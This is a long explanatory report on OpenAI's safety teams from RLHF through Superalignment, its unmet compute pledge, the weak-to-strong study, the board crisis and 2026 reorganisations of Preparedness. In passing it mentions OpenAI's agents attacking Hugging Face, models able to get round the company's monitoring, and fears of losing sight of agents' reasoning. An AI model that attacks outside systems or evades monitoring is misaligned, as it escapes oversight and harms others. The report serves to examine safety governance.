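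After the team had made human feedback training work well enough for a product, some members began to apply it, and they eventually formed a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Others continued long-term research on tasks where people need help from AI to judge the result, such as summarizing whole books. This group lost senior people, including Irving, who moved to DeepMind, and Christiano, who left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, around the time Amodei and others left to found Anthropic. Jan Leike, who came from DeepMind, took over the team.

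### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

In late November 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a new version of its model for developers, and a few days later it released ChatGPT. The previous version, text-davinci-002, had learned by imitating answers that people rated highly. The new one also went through reinforcement learning against a reward model, as InstructGPT had. ChatGPT combined this kind of training with a conversational style and a free website. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

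It is uncertain how much human feedback contributed to that success. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* had tried conversations with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Another pointed out that text-davinci-003 might also have had different original training data, so comparing it with text-davinci-002 doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Developers still use human feedback training, usually alongside feedback from other AI models and training on tasks that software can grade automatically.

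### Safety progress or faster competition

ChatGPT alarmed Google and drew investment into the whole industry, and critics blamed alignment researchers for part of this. Christiano defended his work in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers should put basic solutions into practice before they attempt harder ones, because working systems reveal problems that theory can't settle, and that more ambitious methods such as debate need the same machinery. He also argued that if researchers had held back human feedback training, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and the shock would have been larger when someone made them useful.

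Christiano also thought that human feedback had made little difference to the race. He believed that training a model to imitate good conversations would have produced a similar chatbot, and that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because of its convenient form and because the public did not know how far the technology had already advanced. His main critic in the comments replied that imitation gives developers much less control, especially over what a chatbot must not say. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that it seemed unfit to sell. But this example relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Bing without human feedback, and Christiano's side suspected poor training data.

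In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the imitation-trained model to GPT-3, and preferred the model that was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to both. Reinforcement learning therefore added something that imitation did not, though contractors' ratings don't measure how much it added to ChatGPT's popularity.

Both sides also tried to estimate the harm. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, out of a yearly total that he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano accepted that this was possible and estimated that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI. These are guesses, since nobody can measure the effect, and they differ mostly because the two sides disagree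 about how money turns into progress.

Another commenter argued that the alignment team's work made no difference if capability researchers would have developed human feedback training anyway, and sped up the race if they would not have. Christiano answered that developing the method sooner is a real effect, with costs and benefits to weigh. He was confident that others would have developed it once it became commercially important. By starting early, alignment researchers could move on sooner to the problems it leaves unsolved.

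This defence makes it harder to count human feedback training as a sacrifice for safety. If OpenAI would eventually have paid for it to improve its products, then its spending on the method is weak evidence of how much it would spend on alignment research with no commercial use. The head start was also worth less than Christiano had hoped. He conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the model size needed for debate and similar methods by a factor of about 100. He considered this the best argument that his early work had achieved little, since researchers could have waited for others to develop human feedback training and meanwhile studied methods that worked on smaller models.

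## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its 20% compute pledge, 2023–2024

Training on human feedback works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on AI systems whose answers people could no longer judge. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described the problem as ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent, and admitted that the company had no solution. It warned that such systems could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade.

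Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike said most of the old alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Others came from elsewhere in the company, and the team had about 25 members when it closed. OpenAI also invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply, so it evidently did not expect a shortage of alignment specialists to hold the project back.

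The team did not plan to solve the whole problem itself. It aimed to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of compute to have it do most of the work. That first system would itself need aligning, which the team divided into three tasks:

- Training: People can't grade work they don't understand, so other AI systems would help them judge it. The team would also study how lessons from tasks that people can check carry over to tasks that they can't.
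- Checking: Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
- Stress testing: Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them.

All of this work takes a lot of compute, and stress testing means training models that no customer will use. OpenAI therefore promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It aimed to solve the core technical problems in the same four years, though it conceded that it might fail.

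The promise also helped OpenAI keep its researchers. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. They report that in the spring of 2023 Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and began to argue for an in-house team, and that the promised compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion. Leike told them, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." OpenAI had already lost Dario Amodei and others to Anthropic, so it had a commercial reason to make the promise, whatever its leaders thought about superintelligence.

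### What the pledge required

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned what the 20% meant. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year.

An example with invented figures shows how much these readings differ. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units over the following year, and tripled its use every year after that. It would then use 2,700 units in the fourth year and 4,000 over all four years.

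| Reading of the pledge | Share of use in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units, with 17 of them in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20% of whatever the company uses | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The phrase "secured to date" fits the first two rows best, because it limits the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Someone who heard only that OpenAI was giving 20% of its compute to alignment would probably have imagined the last row, which is 40 times as much. If use doubled each year instead of tripling, the gap would be smaller, but five units would still be only 0.6% of the total in the fourth year.

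Experiments on the newest model also need more compute as models grow, so a team with a fixed five units a year would have to run fewer of them or study older models.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was keeping its pledge, because the announcement did not say how much compute the company had secured or when the team would get its share. Inside the company, Sutskever was in the best position to insist that OpenAI keep the pledge, since he led the team and sat on the board.

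### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its first paper in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full ability of a much stronger model. Nobody can yet test this with people supervising a superhuman system, so the researchers used a small model in place of the people:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
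2. They trained a large model on those imperfect labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Let W be the small model's score, S the score of the large model that learned from it, and C the score of the large model that learned from correct answers. The researchers measured how much of the gap between W and C the large model made up:

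(S − W) / (C − W)

If the small model scores 60%, the large one scores 75% after learning from it, and the ceiling is 90%, the result is 50%. A result of zero means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the large model's score.

A large model could do better than its supervisor because it has often picked up the relevant skill in its original training, so the labels may only need to indicate which skill to use. But it might also learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

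Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. On 22 standard language tests, the largest model typically closed about 25% of the gap when trained on the smallest model's labels. The researchers raised this to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the large model for keeping its own answer, even when the label contradicted it.

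On chess puzzles, the large models made up almost none of the gap when they learned from the smallest ones, but more than 40% when the two models were close in size. Training a series of models, each supervised by the one before, worked better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly.

The method did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, where the large model usually closed only about 10% of the gap. Extra training on the text of the answers, without people's ratings, raised that share by 10 to 20 percentage points. This task matters most for alignment because human feedback training depends on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that such training would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

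The team also gave reasons why even the good results might be too optimistic. Future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than the models in the experiments copied the mistakes of smaller ones. The models in the experiments had also probably seen people do similar tasks in their training data, whereas nobody can supply examples of superhuman work. The team did not train a chatbot against the resulting reward model. Doing so might have exposed errors that a test of the reward model's accuracy would miss.

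In its first six months, the team found a way to study a largely theoretical question by experiment, and greatly improved one of the results with a simple change. This is evidence that the team had a good use for compute, though an executive who doubted the project could have cited the 10% figure.

The experiment also suited a team without much compute. One advantage Burns and colleagues listed was that other researchers could repeat it without an expensive, state-of-the-art model. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) released the code and announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. Deliberately training misaligned models, or running an automated researcher at scale, would have needed far more compute. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

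### How much compute the team received

Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its quarterly compute budget was far smaller, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more between budgets.

Farrow and Marantz report, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the estimate counts processors, it overstates how much computing the team could do.

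In the example above, spreading the pledge evenly would have given the team 5% in its first year. It got 1% or 2%, between a fifth and two-fifths of that. This would have been on schedule if OpenAI had always meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but no source describes such a plan. The two news reports also may not be independent, since some of the same people may have been sources for both.

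The team still had a lot of compute by most researchers' standards. If 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured was worth $1 billion, then 1% to 2% was worth $50 million to $100 million, or $2 million to $4 million for each of the 25 members. The total is 5 to 10 times the value of the grants programme for outsiders. The estimate is rough, partly because the percentages may refer to a larger pool than the one in the pledge.

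The researchers believed the shortfall arose because OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI denies this. Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to Farrow and Marantz, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

If that account is accurate, it is stronger evidence than the refusals, which could have had many causes. Murati's reported answer implies that she, who helped decide on compute, did not think the company could meet the number it had published. It doesn't show when she reached that view, or whether Altman and Sutskever shared it in July 2023.

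OpenAI's Superalignment team was real, even though it never received most of the compute it was promised. The company's chief scientist had made superalignment his main research, some 25 people worked on it, and they produced a serious paper. One of thezvi's headings, "Superalignment Was Always Fake", goes further than the evidence.

No published account gives the amount of compute that OpenAI's other long-term research groups received in the same months, so it is unclear whether the company was short of processors or had given alignment a lower priority.

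### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. He had earlier assembled about 70 pages of Slack messages to show other directors why Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, should not run OpenAI. According to Farrow and Marantz, Sutskever concluded that Altman's conduct did "not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

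Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they say they found no single event that explained Altman's dismissal, only many smaller episodes that made colleagues distrust him. In some of these, directors and executives alleged that Altman had misled them about the safety tests a product needed. Farrow and Marantz also report that he spent hours briefing the board without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Altman told the reporters he had tended to try to please people and had changed over time.

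OpenAI's staff rebelled against Altman's dismissal. Sutskever posted that he "deeply regretted" his part in it, and Altman returned within days. Kahn reports that Sutskever and several other directors involved in the dismissal then left the board. The new board oversaw an inquiry into the affair but published no report. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that every director who joined afterwards had received an oral briefing on it, but a person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie".

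Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), but the verdict did not settle whether the new board paid enough attention to safety.

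Because of the crisis, the Superalignment team lost its most powerful member, Sutskever. He remained an employee until May 2024 but never returned to work. Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it, contradicting some reports that he still led the team remotely. They also said that nobody else on the team had the standing to argue successfully for its compute.

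### Whether the shortage came before the crisis

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties with compute got worse after the crisis. A sixth disagreed with that emphasis and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

If the trouble began in November, the most likely cause is internal politics, since the team's leader had just tried and failed to remove the chief executive. If it began in July, before that crisis, the cause would have to be a general shortage of compute, a preference for commercial work, or a promise that executives made without estimating what it would require.

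Both accounts could be true, since the shortage could have existed before the crisis and then worsened. Murati's reported remark that the pledge had never been realistic supports the sixth source. Leike said in May 2024 that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, which fits the other five. The team also had little time to establish a normal level of support before the crisis. Altman was dismissed only four and a half months after the announcement, which left time for one or two quarterly budgets.

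The team most probably started with far less than its promised share of compute and fell further behind when Sutskever stopped working. The board crisis may have reduced its compute by a lot or very little, and only OpenAI's allocation records for late 2023 and early 2024 would show how much.

### Leike's resignation and the team's end

In mid-May 2024, OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. The company told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Campbell testified, according to The Mendocino Voice, that the team closed at the end of 2024, but Kahn was writing within days of the event and is more likely to have the date right.

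Leike explained his resignation in a series of public posts. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Beyond his own team's budget, he thought that security, monitoring, confidentiality, the effects of AI on society and other subjects needed much more of the company's attention, according to a list quoted by Silicon Republic.

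A writer for Lawfare argued that the best explanation for the team's closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The refused requests and Leike's posts support that view. The speed of the closure is weaker evidence. OpenAI broke up the team almost as soon as both leaders had gone, which might mean executives had been waiting for the chance, or had nobody left to run it. But a company that still wanted a separate team for this problem would probably have tried to appoint a new head.

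Altman and Brockman answered Leike the following day, writing that it is hard to make a technology safe for the first time, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Their longer text, copied in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, called for "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They said there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI and that practical experience with models would help them work out how to get there. They promised to continue safety research on different timescales and accepted that meeting their safety standard might delay releases.

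OpenAI later made this official policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes moving forward in small steps and testing along the way "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states".

OpenAI's experience with human feedback training before and after GPT-3 supports the case for studying real models rather than imagined ones.

But the Superalignment team also ran experiments, and its paper reported work on GPT-4 using the data behind ChatGPT. Companies test a model before release to find out whether it misbehaves in ways that people can recognise, whereas the team was looking for methods that would still work when people could no longer recognise misbehaviour. A company might reasonably expect to learn those methods step by step, as each new model arrives, but it would still have to pay somebody to work on them. The reply defended a way of doing research but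 did not explain why this team had gone short of processors.

Within weeks, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman (Fortune, 2024). The committee would make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across the company.

### Agreements that discouraged criticism

Most of what is known about the team's compute comes from anonymous sources. Some of Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs, and others their shares.

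OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The agreement let the company take back shares they had already earned if they broke the promise or even acknowledged that it existed. Employees were told that they would also lose the shares if they refused to sign. For many people at a fast-growing start-up, such shares are worth more than years of salary.

After Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and was correcting its paperwork. At the end of July, the company told senators that it would not enforce the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. On 1 August, Senator Grassley, who had long taken an interest in whistleblowers, wrote to Altman about the company's non-disclosure agreements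 (Grassley 2024).

The agreements make it harder to judge the years before 2024. In the months up to May 2024, OpenAI lost at least six safety researchers from various teams, besides Sutskever and Leike. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Others left quietly. Because staying quiet could be worth a large sum of money, former staff who said nothing may have had no complaint, or may have kept it to themselves for the money. Those who did talk may have been angrier than most. The 1% to 2% figure could still be right despite these problems, but OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing its own figure.

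### What OpenAI later said it had promised

In July 2024, US Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the 20% pledge. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the commitment had always been meant for safety work across the company rather than for one team.

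Altman said much the same in public. In a post on 1 August, reproduced by NDTV, he described a commitment of at least 20% of compute "to safety efforts across the entire company" and added that OpenAI had said so the previous July.

The 2023 announcement partly supports him. In it, OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said that many teams would contribute. So OpenAI never promised the whole 20% to Sutskever and Leike's team, but it introduced the team and the compute in a single sentence, and the team's members certainly expected a large part of the compute.

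However, Altman's version is broader in another way, because "safety efforts across the entire company" would include making current products such as ChatGPT safer and preventing misuse. The announcement had described the team's work as additional to those efforts. The original pledge was to study one unsolved problem, but ordinary product safety work could count towards Altman's version.

On this reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to use the promised compute, and the promise gets easier to keep each year as the company's total compute grows. In the example, the 20 units are 0.5% of the compute the company would use over the four years. Screening customers' requests and testing new models could use that much without any experiments on superintelligence.

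## OpenAI's safety teams after May 2024: separate units or embedded staff

In the two years after it closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, OpenAI broke up two more teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. It also heavily reorganised another team, Preparedness, and the company and the Financial Times disagree about whether that team still exists. In each case OpenAI gave the work or the staff to other teams, so the closures alone don't show that it did less safety work.

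But the company was also losing safety staff. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" rather than leaving as a group. He was counting from outside the company, and his figure may leave out new hires. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* later listed 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI.

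### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, its senior adviser for AGI readiness, left after six years at the company. Brundage had advised executives and the board on what OpenAI needed to do before it built AGI. According to his farewell message to staff, reproduced in the Obsolete Newsletter, the team's economists would move to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, the other members would join various teams, and some projects would go to Mission Alignment. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify the other members' new jobs.

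Brundage explained in the message why he was leaving but not why the team had to end. He wanted to publish freely, and he wrote elsewhere that OpenAI's limits on his publishing had "become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. The newsletter suggested that he kept his tone mild because harsher criticism might have discouraged other safety-minded people from joining OpenAI, where they could still do some good.

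OpenAI lost internal advice and criticism with this team more than it lost alignment experiments. The same is true of the Mission Alignment team, despite its name. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its purpose was to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, transferred its seven employees and made Achiam "chief futurist". He resigned that July.

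Mission Alignment had seven people who mainly promoted OpenAI's mission, so it could not have replaced Superalignment, where about 25 people ran experiments on large models. Gizmodo nonetheless described it as apparently Superalignment's successor. The closure of Mission Alignment is therefore little evidence about OpenAI's spending on alignment research.

Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment all ended when their leaders left or changed jobs. This fits the internal-politics explanation, in which a team depends on one senior person to defend it. The same pattern would also appear if OpenAI had built small teams around particular people and saw no need for the teams without them.

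### Preparedness and its leaders

The Preparedness team was more involved in decisions about releases. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to find out whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. That December, OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which described how it would track such risks and protect against them.

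The team's first head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, held the job until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the job in early 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team.

After Candela's move, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had put all safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group led by Sandhini Agarwal, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had therefore spread out the work more than a year before the Financial Times reported that the team was gone. It at least partly changed course in February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

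### What the framework requires

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and it is supposed to stop further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

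The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Under these rules, even a strong Preparedness team could only have advised against a release.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, found the new version clearer than the old one and better on the risks of misaligned models inside the company. But it also concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

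OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet the new definition of severe harm. The company said it would address persuasion through other rules, including limits on political campaigning. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the first version's Critical threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests.

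OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a new clause under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model in these circumstances.

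These conditions rest on an argument about marginal risk. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding its own. But OpenAI's safeguards now depend partly on the least careful company at the frontier. Two companies with this clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could use it against a rival with comparable safeguards. A third company with weak safeguards, however, could lower the minimum for both. The clause also supports the view that competition affects safety decisions, since it lets OpenAI change its safeguards in response to what rivals do.

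### Shorter tests

In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested it was unfair to say testing had been reduced.

According to the new framework, OpenAI was releasing models more often because progress in reasoning had allowed it to improve them without a major new training run each time. It therefore planned to test them faster by relying more on automated tests, and to have experts check periodically that these tests measured the right things.

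A shorter test can be just as thorough if a computer does work that people used to do. An automated test can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But if researchers want to know whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, they have to wait for the beginners to do that work.

More frequent releases can also reduce testing even if the team isn't cut. In a hypothetical example, testers who used to spend 90 days on each of two models a year now spend 10 days on each of twelve. Total testing time falls from 180 days to 120, and each model gets a ninth of the time it did before.

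OpenAI abandoned a promise to test versions of its models with extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests help show what someone could do with a model after deliberately improving its dangerous abilities. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see the framework updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had also just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

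### Safety moves under research

OpenAI also gave the pace of releases as its reason for reorganising its safety teams in July 2026. According to WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety.

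Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese after the departure of Johannes Heidecke, who had led the group since 2024. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. But Glaese had been running alignment, so the change did not simply put product managers in charge of safety.

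Heidecke was one of several senior safety staff to leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists Achiam, Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Commercial executives were leaving too, including chief revenue officer Denise Dresser and former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap. OpenAI was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Turnover on this scale suggests that the safety departures were part of a wider change of management, though losing so many experienced people at once could still have weakened OpenAI's safety work.

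### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead said that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development.

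An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), The Next Web repeated the Financial Times report before asking OpenAI for comment, and later added the company's denial. The article notes that both sides accept the main change, which is that senior staff now divide the work by subject. It also says that nobody appears to have lost a job, which casts doubt on Engadget's description of the changes as "staff cuts". Scandinaro stayed to work on the consequences of AI systems that improve themselves.

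The two sides may therefore disagree mostly about what makes a group of people a team. OpenAI said it had research leaders across the three subjects but did not name them. It mentioned no head of Preparedness between those leaders and Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems. If a separate team needs its own head and budget, Preparedness is probably no longer one, even if the same people still do the same work.

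The change came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One might have expected OpenAI to respond by strengthening the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Brockman's explanation is consistent with that if integration did give the team's members more influence. If the aim was to cut side projects before a share listing, the change is harder to explain as a response to danger.

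OpenAI was still applying the framework after the reported closure. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, based on tests from the previous few days and expert judgement. Staff were therefore still running the tests and reporting bad news, but a week is too short to show whether the new arrangement works.

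### Since August 2026

In September, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop human feedback training at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

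Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

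OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a serious breach of trust. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from the investigation. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may become more cautious about talking to outside experts.

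David Robinson, who had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned that month. He blamed a culture in which the company "sprints from one launch to the next", according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. Reorganising the safety teams would not by itself fix the pace he complained about. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

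### The case for each design

Some safety experts thought OpenAI had been wrong to make Superalignment a separate team. They told The Information in 2024 that such a team can create an "us-versus-them dynamic" with other researchers. The Next Web similarly argues that a central team may file warnings that nobody acts on, whereas embedded staff work beside the engineers who can fix the problem.

OpenAI's history gives this argument some support, since the Superalignment team could not get the processors it wanted, whereas OpenAI used human feedback training to build ChatGPT.

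The case for a separate team is strongest when safety staff and product staff disagree. Suppose an embedded tester finds a fault two days before a launch. She has to ask her manager for a delay, and the company may judge that manager by whether the launch happens on time. The head of a separate team could take the matter to the chief executive, who would then hear both sides. If one executive runs both research and safety, that executive may settle the dispute before anyone more senior knows about it. Journalists, regulators and employees can also more easily hold a named team to account for a bad decision.

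Dividing the work by subject also causes difficulty because some dangers affect every subject. According to the framework, a model able to get round OpenAI's monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce all other risks. A cybersecurity specialist might discover this ability, but the people guarding against biological weapons would also need to know. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, could recognize that the discovery matters to both. However, OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the second version of the framework, so outsiders could not tell whether they had the right expertise.

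Whether safety staff should be embedded or in a separate unit probably depends on their work. People who test and monitor new models benefit from working alongside the engineers, as long as they can also report problems to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. Long-term alignment research isn't tied to a launch, and researchers who do it inside a product team may be repeatedly pulled away to help with the next release, so they benefit more from having their own budget.

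### Telling a reorganisation from a cut

| Evidence | If OpenAI only reorganised | If it also cut safety work | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | A similar number do similar work a year later | Staff leave without replacement or drift into product work | Kokotajlo's count fell by almost half in 2024; there is no comparable count for 2026 |
| Compute | Safety researchers keep their processors after a move | Their allocation shrinks | OpenAI has not published its allocations |
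| Tests of each model | Faster tests cover the same dangers | Whole kinds of test disappear | OpenAI added automated tests but dropped a promise to test specially trained versions |
| Objections | Safety advice sometimes delays a launch | Leaders overrule it, or staff stop giving it | OpenAI reported Astra's possible Critical rating; it has not said how often leaders reject advice |

The last row would be the easiest for OpenAI to complete. The company could report each year how many of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations its leaders had rejected, without revealing anything about its models. Turner's draft rules for Google included a similar yearly report to staff.

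In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). One section covers who is responsible for managing risks, and another covers how the company can change its rules. Regulators may also be able to compare the arrangements before and after July 2026 and check whether each risk still had an owner with enough staff to test for it.

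## Anthropic: a company founded on safety, under competition

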